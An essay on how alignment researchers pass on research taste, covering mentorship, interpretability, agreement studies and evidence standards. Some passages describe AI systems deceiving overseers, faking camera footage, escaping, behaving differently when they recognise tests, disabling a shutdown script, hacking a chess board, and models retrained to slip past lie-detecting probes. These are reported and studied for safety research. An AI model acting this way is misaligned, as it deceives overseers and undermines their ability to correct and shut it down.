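When L got stuck on mathematics for his master's thesis, he would take it to a supervisor who was a PhD student, and in an hour together they would get further than L had in several hours alone. He would then take it to another supervisor, a professor, who within fifteen minutes had tried something that worked. L thought the professor's feel for which step to try next made more difference than the speed at algebra that came with experience. He reports that good PhD students often say they match their adviser technically, but that the adviser is much better at judging quickly whether a direction is promising.

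A small advantage of this kind compounds over several steps. In L's example, a proof takes four steps. Someone with an 80% chance of picking the right move at each step gets through all four 41% of the time, while someone with a 60% chance does so only 13% of the time. A mentee who watches can see which move the professor tried first and how soon they gave up on a bad one, but not which moves the professor rejected without trying.

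When Wentworth took on his apprentice, he distinguished two kinds of skills a mentor can pass on. A mentee could learn some from a textbook or from practice, and the mentor only speeds this up by pointing out mistakes as they happen and explaining the general pattern behind them. Others are skills the mentor wouldn't notice having or wouldn't know how to explain, and Wentworth thought mentees learn these mainly through demonstration. The mentor does the task, the mentee tries it, and over many days the mentee hopefully picks up enough to imitate it, even if neither can say how their approaches differed.

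By June 2022, Wentworth had become more optimistic about explanation. In *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?*, he guesses that much of an expert's hidden skill consists of keeping track of extra information while doing a task. A programmer might keep a rough estimate of how long the code will take to run. When mathematicians stated a theorem to Richard Feynman, he would imagine an object that met each condition as they added it, then tell them if the theorem was false for that object. A student watching him would have seen him catch the error but would not have known about the object. Asking him how he did it might not have helped, because he might have assumed everybody did the same. Wentworth therefore recommends asking "what are you tracking in your head?"

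If he is right, some of the skills he had thought people could learn only from demonstration are what Collins calls relational knowledge, and nobody had asked the right question. He presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't defend it at length. Polanyi's subjects named the wrong syllables, which is a reason to check a mentor's answer against what the mentor does. But the apprenticeship gives some support to asking mentors. Wentworth came to think it very important to keep a concrete example in mind, as Feynman did, and he realised only late on that Aysajan lacked this habit. Working alongside Wentworth had apparently not been enough for Aysajan to pick it up.

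Wentworth turned this habit and several others into exercises for MATS. In one, a person explains an idea while their partner keeps complaining that the examples aren't concrete enough. People said they got a lot out of doing each exercise once, but Wentworth had no idea whether the skills would last.

A later participant, Rohan, kept a day-by-day record of the six-week course, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. Wentworth shared his opinions as well as teaching techniques. In one workshop, participants had to pick a proposed alignment strategy and find its closest counterpart in ordinary life. For debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, the counterpart was jury trials. Wentworth thought the failings of juries were a pretty bad sign for debate. Rohan was inclined to agree, but wanted to hear the best case for debate before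 dismissing it. The exercise was meant to teach the use of existing evidence, and it also moved him slightly towards Wentworth's view of debate.

Rohan seems to have been unusually careful to track which claims he had borrowed. He kept writing "John thinks" next to them in his notes so that he could still tell later. On the day Wentworth gave feedback on everyone's plans, Rohan thought most of the value came from interesting things Wentworth said in passing, and that people could also get this by reading a lot of his posts. At least some of what a mentor offers in meetings may therefore be available to anyone who reads enough of their writing.

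### Giving and withholding attention

A mentor may answer one message within the hour and another after a week because they prefer the first idea, or because they had a deadline. The mentee usually can't tell which, and may drop a good idea just because the mentor was busy. The pattern becomes more informative over a few months. If the mentor keeps returning to one part of the project and never asks about another, the mentee will probably stop working on the other part without being told to.

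Mentees watch for these signs partly because mentors have limited time. For the round that ended in March 2026, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* described a paid five-week online trial for about 32 people, admitted after a research task of 12 to 20 hours. About eight of them would continue for a further twelve weeks in Berkeley, so roughly three in four would lose access to their mentor after five weeks. Participants therefore had a strong reason to find out quickly what Nanda liked, and it would be hard to tell whether someone had come to share his judgement or had just learned to produce work he approved of. By contrast, one relatively junior MATS mentor told prospective fellows that they could expect help with things like code review, which some senior mentors might be too busy to give.

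Peers make up for some of the shortage of mentors' attention. After running teams at MATS, Wentworth concluded that about three people working full time on the same problem in the same room were much more focused than people in other arrangements, for the same amount of his attention. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the 63 scholars in that round rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, but only 38% called it the most valuable part of the programme. These ratings measure satisfaction, which is a poor guide to whether the scholars' judgement improved.

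### Sixty judgements and one or two projects

To see what a mentee can and can't learn from a mentor's answers, suppose they meet weekly for twelve weeks, and at each meeting the mentor gives an opinion on five decisions, such as which of two experiments to run or whether to pursue an odd result. The mentee gets 60 examples of the mentor's judgement. In the same period, the mentee finishes one project, or perhaps two, and gets only one or two verdicts on whether the original idea was any good.

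Suppose also that each decision is between two options, and that the mentor is right 65% of the time, while a newcomer who guesses is right half the time. The mentor has given 39 good answers and 21 bad ones, and the mentee doesn't know which are which. A mentee who learns to imitate the mentor perfectly goes from 50% to 65%. That is a large improvement for three months' work, but the mentee also copies all the mentor's mistakes.

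Suppose a different mentee is right 70% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the mentor, who is right 65% of the time. They would agree on 56% of decisions, either because both are right (0.70 × 0.65) or because both are wrong (0.30 × 0.35). Someone tossing a coin would agree with the mentor 50% of the time. To the mentor, this mentee would seem to have learned almost nothing, despite being the better judge.

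The kind of mistakes the mentor makes also matters. If they are scattered, because the mentor was tired or skimmed the draft, a mentee who learns the general pattern and misses the exceptions could become more accurate than the mentor. But if the mentor consistently undervalues anything that takes longer than a month, many of the 21 bad answers are the same mistake repeated, and the mentee will learn it as a rule. A second experienced researcher might have labelled some of those decisions differently, which would at least alert the mentee that the mentor's answers were in doubt.

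A mentee can correct a mentor's judgment only once the outcome is known. Suppose a mentor makes 60 decisions during a fellowship and gets 35% of each kind wrong. Forty concern bugs, baselines and small experiments that people can settle within days. The mentor gets 14 of these wrong, and a careful mentee will find out about most of them. The other 20 concern questions such as which direction deserves two years of work, or whether a result on present models will hold for much more capable ones. The mentor gets seven of these wrong, and the mentee can't find out which ones during the fellowship.

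L suggests that mentoring is most valuable where feedback from the world is worst, because it saves the most time there. This is probably true if the mentor has seen enough outcomes to learn from them. A researcher who has seen 30 projects succeed or fail can save a newcomer years. But a mentee is also least able to catch a mentor's mistakes where feedback is worst. And for some of the largest questions in alignment, such as whether today's methods will work on a system that can recognise every test, the mentor has seen no outcomes either and may be repeating their own mentor's answer.

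It would be hard even to show that a mentor's judgement on such questions was better than guessing. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 70 decisions with known outcomes to have a good chance of distinguishing someone who is right 65% of the time from someone tossing a coin. A mentor could build that record for small experiments within a couple of years, but not for predictions about systems that nobody has built.

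## Judging which problems matter, and how far researchers agree

A mentee who can't check a mentor's judgement against outcomes can at least ask how the mentor reached it. Several senior alignment researchers have written down how they choose problems, and their methods differ enough that newcomers trained in different ones might disagree about whether to take on the same project.

### Looking for a story in which it fails

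In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, the theorist who founded the Alignment Research Center, describes alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI and trying to tell a plausible story in which that training produces a system that strategically deceives its makers and resists correction. If he can tell such a story, he repairs the training method or looks for a new one.

Christiano imagines a company that trains an AI to predict what its cameras will see after any action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans whose videos it expects them to rate highly. Eventually the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that quietly takes control of the cameras and feeds them fake footage more attractive than any real future. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually, but he only needs it to be plausible.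 When Rohin Shah, later a colleague of Nanda's at Google DeepMind, asked how compelling a story had to be, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows it isn't.

Sometimes the flaw is in the story of how a training method could fail. Christiano once imagined an AI that modelled the world atom by atom, in terms no person could follow. He then noticed that a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. He revised the story to give the AI a coarser model that was still alien to people, and this again posed a problem for the training method he was testing.

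He works this way partly because thinking of one failure takes less time than measuring how a system behaves. A method that survives this test might also work whatever future AI turns out to be like. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a method with no plausible way to fail at 25–50%. Many people told him this was far too optimistic, since any method must fail under some conditions. Others objected that no real neural network would learn the simple, extreme kinds of reasoning in his stories. He answered that a technique that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning, which is reasonable but hard to test. He also gave roughly even odds that there would be no big theoretical insight and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

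### Starting with a few messages to a model

Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, says he sometimes works out how a project would reduce risk (its theory of change) while the project is under way. He explains in *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), an interview with Mikita Balesni, that trying an idea may take a couple of hours or just a few messages to a model, so he loses little time if the direction turns out not to matter. A quick result also gives him something to show colleagues when he asks whether the direction is important. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he says that his criteria for collaborators suit his own highly experimental work, and that researchers can succeed in different ways.

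Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind also wants researchers to start experiments early, but asks them to justify the project sooner. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why the team gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. For a focused project, the team now chooses a "North Star", a goal that would directly help advanced AI go well, and then a *proxy task*, which they can measure on today's models. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star.

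They came to this largely through disappointment with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many simpler features. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress mainly by how accurately the tool could reproduce the original activity with a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how accurate a useful tool had to be. The team learned much more from testing the tool on tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still think the tool is good at finding things nobody knew to look for, but not good enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

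Nanda's team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. Researchers who are exploring without a proxy task should set a deadline for finding one and extend it at most once. They should also try the simplest methods first. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found confusion about which of two instructions took priority. After they clarified the instruction, the model always complied, so they didn't need to study its internals.

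Some researchers who do this kind of work don't want a measurable task from the start. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% on tests of misaligned behaviour, apparently because it could tell they were tests. When the team subtracted the internal pattern associated with recognising a test, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Nanda and colleagues use this study as their motivating example, but Lindsey told them that he finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check, and that his team gets its insights by playing around with a model until they understand what is going on.

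Critics think the pragmatic approach will lead people away from the most important discoveries. One commenter on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that when interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on a metric, the work that survives is whatever beat them, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some of the field to do it. But they expect too many people to choose it, because researchers enjoy it.

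The team thanks Shah for years of conversations and says he had reached many of the same conclusions long before it did. But it doubts that it could have reached its conclusion about sparse autoencoders with any confidence without the proxy tasks. It seems that an experienced colleague's argument, repeated over years, had limited effect on the team's taste until its own results agreed. One commenter, a long-standing sceptic, thought the outcome was foreseeable and urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture", mentioning Chris Olah, the researcher most associated with the ambitious approach.

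In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), which is about getting better at choosing problems, Olah advised people to question the taste around them. In the first exercise, a researcher lists ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they still disagree on after thinking about it. In another, the researcher asks how their own taste, or their community's, has been wrong in the past few years, and tries to state the best case for a neighbouring school of thought. The first exercise will tend to bring a mentee's taste closer to the mentor's, and the other gives the mentee a chance to notice that this has happened.

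Olah also describes PhD students who bend their interests into something their adviser will accept, and end up with ideas chosen for compromise instead of quality. He suggests that they either move to a group that shares their interests or adopt their current group's interests for a while and try to choose well within them. When he asked for other people's advice, Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher, said that most of his errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere are less likely to be giving advice.

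### One lie detector, two verdicts

Suppose a mentee wants to build a lie detector for language models. They would record a model's internal activity while it tells the truth and lies, train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to distinguish the two, and run the probe on a deployed model.

A mentor who works like Christiano would look for a way this could go wrong. People have to label the training examples, so the examples can only include statements that people can check. The probe might therefore learn to detect statements that people would call false instead of statements that the model believes are false. These differ when the model knows something people don't, which is when a lie detector would matter most. The company might also keep retraining the model until the probe stops flagging lies, and end up with a model that lies in a way the probe misses. Both failures are consistent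 with everything the mentor knows, so the mentor rules out the probe as a solution, perhaps within an hour and without running any experiments. The mentee might then spend a year on the harder question of whether any training method could make a probe track what the model believes.

A mentor who follows Nanda's approach would start with the North Star, such as catching a capable model that deceives its overseers. The proxy task might be a set of conversations in which researchers gave today's models a reason to lie and know when they did. Nanda and colleagues warn that a detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception, so the mentor would insist on harder cases. The mentee would also have to try simpler methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning or asking a second model to judge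 the conversation. Suppose after two weeks the second model catches 85% of the lies and the mentee's probe catches 70%, with equally many false alarms. The mentor would probably drop the probe unless it caught lies that the second model missed. If the results were reversed, the mentee would keep working on the probe and test it on new kinds of lies.

Only the second mentor's verdict depends on how the probe scores on today's models. Both could accept that the probe might fail on a much more capable system. Part of their disagreement is about whether the first truly dangerous systems will resemble current language models. Nanda and colleagues think they will probably be fairly similar, at least if they arrive soon, while Christiano wants a method that works either way.

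The two mentors are also judging different things. One asks whether the probe would solve the problem, and the other asks whether the next two weeks of work are worth doing. Christiano might be glad for somebody else to build the probe. But a mentee with twelve weeks has to either build it or work on something else, and will probably leave thinking that the choice they saw was the obvious one.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

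Researchers who all run experiments might agree more than these two mentors would. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how far such researchers agree. They wanted to find out whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, and needed human judgements for comparison.

The study began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. After several rounds of filtering, the set contained 45 questions, some written by hand, with three proposals each. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (an idea an experienced full-time researcher might have). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or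 strong.

Four researchers independently scored the answers to each question. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about 12 minutes per question, and revised their scores.

To estimate agreement, Baig and colleagues took one researcher's preference between two proposals and compared it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of that conversation. They left out ties, so people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. For proposals answering the same question, the results were:

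| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, researchers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Afterwards, they agreed no more than before, except where they were strongly confident. The headline rise from 53% to 68% combines the effects of discussion and of keeping only confident judgements. Among confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Each of these last two figures comes from 70 or fewer comparisons, so the nine-point difference could easily be chance.

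Comparing people across pairs was sensible, because two people who have just talked may agree only because they talked. Similarly, a mentor and mentee might converge over twelve weeks of meetings without coming any closer to the views of other researchers.

An agreement rate of 53% is compatible with researchers having modest skill at picking the better proposal. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher identifies it 62% of the time, making mistakes independently. Two researchers would both be right 38% of the time (0.62 × 0.62) and both wrong 14% of the time (0.38 × 0.38), so they would agree on about 53% of pairs. The proposals may also have been unusually hard to tell apart, since the same model wrote all of them and 72% of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3.

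### What the filter keeps

To get comparisons with a clear winner, Baig and colleagues kept only those in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. For proposals answering the same question, agreement rose to 83%, but fewer than 20 comparisons were left.

Baig and colleagues got more comparisons by pairing proposals that answered different questions. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they constructed a second opinion by drawing a score for each from researchers in the other pair. The two scores could come from different people, who might use the scale differently, and Baig and colleagues think this makes their estimate slightly too low. They then allowed each proposal to appear at most ten times, which left 92 comparisons. Agreement was 77% overall and 83% on the 50 comparisons where a single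 other researcher had scored both proposals. The overall figure depended a little on which comparisons they dropped, ranging from 70% to 82% when they dropped them at random.

The 77% therefore describes cases in which somebody was sure and saw a large difference. A mentor would be wrong to tell a mentee that experienced researchers agree about three-quarters of the time. Just three researchers also supplied 79 of the 92 preferences in the final set, and one of them supplied 38, although the other researchers' scores were used to check these preferences.

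The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of these preferences, and chance could explain the results of nearly all the others. Baig and colleagues also showed the models examples of the researchers' past judgements, which helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Mentees can also rely on such rules, which predict a mentor's approval fairly well but stop working when someone proposes a technique the mentor hasn't seen.

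Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 5% it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question. In another 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix most of these. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. (The remaining 19% had other causes.)

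A mentor could pass on either of these last two kinds of difference. The mentee may be able to test an expectation about whether a technique generalises, at least on current models. But no experiment can refute a preference for important long shots over safe small projects, and a mentee might reasonably keep their own preference.

The researchers in this study probably had more in common than researchers across the field do. Baig and colleagues asked them to imagine that they were mentors choosing four-month empirical projects for two fellows, so none had to compare an experiment with a theoretical question that might take two years. If half of them had worked like Christiano, they would probably have agreed even less. This evidence suggests that researchers share some taste, enough to agree when one proposal is much better than another. But many of the choices a mentor makes each week are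 closer than that, and from those a mentee mostly learns one person's judgement.

### Scoring choices by their results

Researchers can also agree without being right. Ten researchers may prefer the same proposal because they saw that it would work or because they were influenced by the same forum post. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring decisions by their outcomes.

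Jaffe and Sherburn set eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or training a model to resist hostile prompts. A person or an AI model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and a separate AI agent writes all the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the result much. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model would be twice as efficient.

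By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert. The estimate is rough because there were so few tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Several of the judgments mentors teach by reacting to graphs can be tested this way, including whether to believe a small improvement. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A mentor could similarly test whether their habit of dropping an idea after two bad results saves time or throws away good ideas.

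Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and supplied the scoring rule, and they say they do not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. For four tasks they also hid the rule, so the model had to decide how to measure progress. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be confident about the drop. The experts could see the rule, which makes the second comparison unfair to the model. Alignment researchers rarely get a scoring rule with their problem. Nanda's team lost much of a year partly because it was tracking the wrong number.

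In one study, Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best experts on those four tasks with the rule visible, but in the other it was close to chance at predicting which safety proposals researchers would prefer. Perhaps it can choose experiments but not problems, or perhaps researchers' preferences among these proposals have little to do with which would succeed. To find out, someone would have to carry out many of the proposals, including ones the researchers disliked.

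Other researchers have looked for quicker ways to score how well a problem was chosen. *TastyBench* (2025) separates strategic taste, choosing which problem to work on, from tactical taste, choosing how to approach it, and measures success by how quickly papers gather citations. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the research literature up to 2025 and checked how closely the models' proposals matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The models did fairly well on broad directions and much worse on concrete approaches.

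Researchers score well on both measures if they anticipate what other researchers will take up. Someone who chose to work on sparse autoencoders in early 2024 would probably have scored very well on either, though Nanda's team now thinks the field put too much into them. A researcher who worked alone on a neglected problem that turned out to matter in ten years would not score well on either.

Neither Baig and colleagues nor Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether researchers trained by the same mentor agree more than others do. A fellowship could adapt Baig and colleagues' design by asking fellows from different streams to score the same proposals, then comparing agreement within and between streams. If the true agreement rates were 63% within streams and 53% between them, the fellowship would need about 380 comparisons of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference, more than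 twice as many in total as Baig and colleagues had before discussion. The fellows would need to score the proposals in their first week as well as their last, in case the mentors had picked people who already agreed with them.

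## What counts as good evidence

A mentee who gets a first result has to decide whether to believe it. LessWrong's page on research taste lists advice from several alignment researchers. Lawrence Chan tells newcomers to run an experiment as soon as they can, Mark Xu explains how to make steady progress without running any, and Steven Byrnes warns against academic ideas of what good work looks like. Someone who reads all three still won't know when a result is finished, and will probably learn that from whoever they work with.

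### Touching reality

Chan wrote his advice at the end of 2022, after talking to MATS fellows and other newcomers. A typical newcomer had read a few machine-learning papers and more forum posts, and hoped to combine several recent ideas into an ambitious project. Chan thought this rarely worked, because many published claims are wrong and even sound methods often depend on details left out of the write-up. He urged newcomers to "touch reality", which means checking a belief in a way that could prove it wrong. An experiment counts, and so does a theory precise enough to prove new theorems in, but writing code or inventing a formalism isn't enough by itself.

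Early in his career, Chan worked on a project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which estimate the uncertainty of their own answers. Impressive professors had published strong results with them, but after several months the project came to nothing. A few months later, an engineer at the centre found that many of these methods, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. As far as Chan knows, nobody wrote this up, so another group reading the same papers could have wasted months on the same methods, while a mentor at the centre could have quickly warned a newcomer about them.

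These mentors accept a small, rough result as a reason to continue. They distrust an untested idea, however plausible it sounds, and want to reproduce even a famous author's result before relying on it. They disagree about how rough the first test can be. Chan recommended toy examples, but Scott Emmons replied that in deep learning, improvements on toy examples often disappear on real ones. He advised spending almost no time on toy examples when the idea is mainly empirical. Nanda's team now leans the same way, and wants a stronger justification for studying toy models and very small language models because it considers them too artificial.

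### Proofs and counterexamples

Most of Xu's guide to theoretical research came out of long conversations with Christiano, so it is partly a record of how a senior theorist judges work. Xu compares Christiano's cycle of proposals and failure stories to experiment, with cases simple enough to work through by hand serving as the evidence. He thinks many people instead imagine theory as somebody sitting in a room until a brilliant insight arrives.

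In one of Xu's cases, two cameras watch a diamond. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera. The theorist wants a general method for finding the part of an AI's internal model that stands for the diamond itself. A method fails if it instead picks the part that stands for "both cameras show a diamond", because that is also true when someone has hacked both.

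Now suppose a single hack, *h*, affects both cameras. Each shows a diamond if *d* or *h* is true, so swapping *d* and *h* changes nothing. No method that uses only these formulas can tell the diamond from the hack. This follows from logic alone, so no experiment could overturn it. Xu then goes back to the real situation and asks what the formulas left out, rather than concluding that the real problem is impossible. A counterexample settles what happens under the stated conditions, but someone still has to judge whether the world meets them.

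Xu won't accept a feeling that an algorithm is "intuitively broken" until he can say exactly where it breaks. He also warns that a complicated algorithm may pass every case only because a much simpler rule would have passed them too. He would start to worry after about three days on one kind of activity, such as proposing algorithms without looking for failures, and he expects every few weeks of work to produce concrete examples or algorithms. Theorists trained this way get frequent correction, but from cases they chose themselves.

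### Arguments about systems nobody has built

Many arguments about future AI have no proof or experiment to support them. Researchers who rely on such arguments accept one if each step still seems to hold for a system far more capable than today's. Like Daniel's mentor, they distrust reassuring results from present models. They also say that anyone who waits for experimental proof of danger may wait too long.

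Much then depends on how capable the imagined system is. In the interview *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, describes stories in which people ask an AI perhaps one yes-or-no question a day. The AI notices rounding errors in its hardware, infers the whole outside world from them, and tricks everybody into letting it escape. He says the people telling these stories don't know how clever a superintelligence would be, so they assume it is arbitrarily clever, an assumption many others dispute. A mentee who hears such a story from a convinced mentor could easily miss that assumption.

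Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) give arguments of this sort a more limited role in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They discuss *scheming*, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They accept that scheming is possible in theory, since training by reward often produces unintended behaviour, the training text is full of human deception, and AI agents already set themselves intermediate goals. They treat these points as reasons to look for scheming, and want separate evidence that current systems do it. This seems a sensible rule for newcomers. An argument can show that something might happen, which may be enough to stop a company relying on a particular safeguard, but it can't show how often it happens.

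### Controls and boring explanations

Academic machine learning researchers usually ask what a result would have looked like if the exciting explanation were false. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers studying scheming have often failed to ask this, and they compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Herb Terrace had hoped his chimpanzee Nim would act as an interpreter, but he recorded every session and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim's signs without realising it.

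In one study, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model that simply follows instructions would do the same. In another, researchers reported that models hacked a chess program, but their definition of hacking included moves that were merely unexpected and could have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They also suggest replacing the frightening story in an experiment with a dull one. If a model also wavers between two contradictory instructions about recommending desserts, its wavering over whether to shut down is weaker evidence that it resists being turned off.

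One review found no sign that any of the primary papers it covered had passed formal peer review. It credits the field with sharing code and data, and reports that more papers now include controls. But a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community wrote most of the papers, and the review describes groupthink as a constant risk. A mentee in that community may well get all their criticism from people who expect the same answer as the mentor.

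Nanda's mentees mostly run experiments, and he asks them for much of the same caution. He guesses that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough and often never tested some simple, boring explanation. To the person doing the work, too little scepticism "just feels like doing research." He has found that telling people to be more sceptical does little, so he gives them checks that change as the project goes on.

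Early on, a mentee should assume that the right explanation is probably "something I haven't thought of yet". They can study a single prompt in depth, and believing something false for a while does little harm if they keep trying to disprove it. Nanda warns against too much doubt at this stage, because people have to explore an unproven idea before they can design a good test of it. Once the mentee has a definite hypothesis, they should ask whether it makes their observations more likely than a rival hypothesis does. They should also rely more on numbers and choose any case studies at random so that they can't pick the flattering ones, though a single example is enough to show that something exists. When they write up the work, he wants them to report negative results and discuss the main limitations. By these standards, a result is finished when the author has tested the boring explanations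 they can think of and can say which doubts remain.

### One feature and two mentors

Suppose a mentee trains a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Nanda's team came to doubt, and finds a feature that activates on nearly every harmful request in a dataset and on few harmless ones. The model appears to have an internal signal for harmful intent.

A mentor like Chan would have the mentee write twenty new prompts that afternoon, including politely worded harmful requests and harmless ones full of alarming words. They would then read a random sample of the texts that activate the feature. Nanda's team did a similar check and found that one of its best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones was apparently detecting question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The feature would have separated the two sets equally well whether it detected harm or punctuation,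 so the separation wasn't evidence for either. If the mentee's feature passes both checks, the mentor might ask them to artificially strengthen it and see whether the model refuses more often. If it does, the mentor would probably let them build on the feature the same week.

A mentor from academic machine learning would ask what the mentee would have found if the autoencoder had learned almost nothing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by setting parts of an autoencoder to random values, then freezing them or limiting how much they could change during training. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for how well individual features matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do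 Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders often got similar interpretability scores on language models with random weights and on trained ones. The academic mentor would give the mentee little credit for a high score until they had run the random versions too.

One of the crippled versions was not very random. Its features could move until their cosine similarity to their random starting directions fell to 0.8, so training could supply up to 36% of a feature's squared length (1 − 0.8²). But Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this objection. They generated artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. The autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data, yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%.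 They found the common features but missed the rare ones, which contribute little to the total error. If a model seldom deceives anyone, these tools might miss a feature for deception.

Two mentors could agree on every fact about a feature and still reach opposite verdicts. One would consider it good enough to use as a lead, while the other would say that the mentee can't yet claim it is how the model represents harmful intent, and might ask for several more weeks of work.

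### What a failed test should change

The prediction about unfamiliar data that Nanda's team got wrong also concerned harmful intent. In March 2025 the team reported training classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and testing them on 3,850 others, some of which used unfamiliar tricks to get past a model's refusals. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used a handful of autoencoder features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones.

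Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what this showed. He thought that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that coped better with new data, in which case the failure was weak evidence about autoencoders in particular. The team replied that it had changed its mind because of several failed applications, many technical flaws and a shortage of convincing successes. It also admitted that, in hindsight, it was much less sure that an ideal autoencoder should have done better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper, reported a similar result. Autoencoders beat simple methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve results.

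Marks used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without labelled examples of gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. This made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder tasks, but he said it didn't undermine the conceptual argument that interpretability could solve such problems when almost nothing else could. He may be right, since an easy task is a poor test of a method meant for hard ones. But someone could give the same reply after every failure, so a mentee would do well to ask beforehand which result would count against the argument.

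### Forums and journals

Much of this dispute took place on a forum, and researchers disagree about whether it belongs there. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer in December 2025 that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Forum readers often respond quickly and in detail. Conference reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many have had ChatGPT do their reviewing that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, publicly condemned the practice.

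Transformer, whose main funder also supports many of the groups it describes, also reports drawbacks. Safety researchers outside universities tended to tell Krueger that they didn't publish in the usual venues because everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, or they were too busy. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, researchers must earn existing members' trust, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Newcomers may therefore learn what counts as good work from the people who decide whether to admit them.

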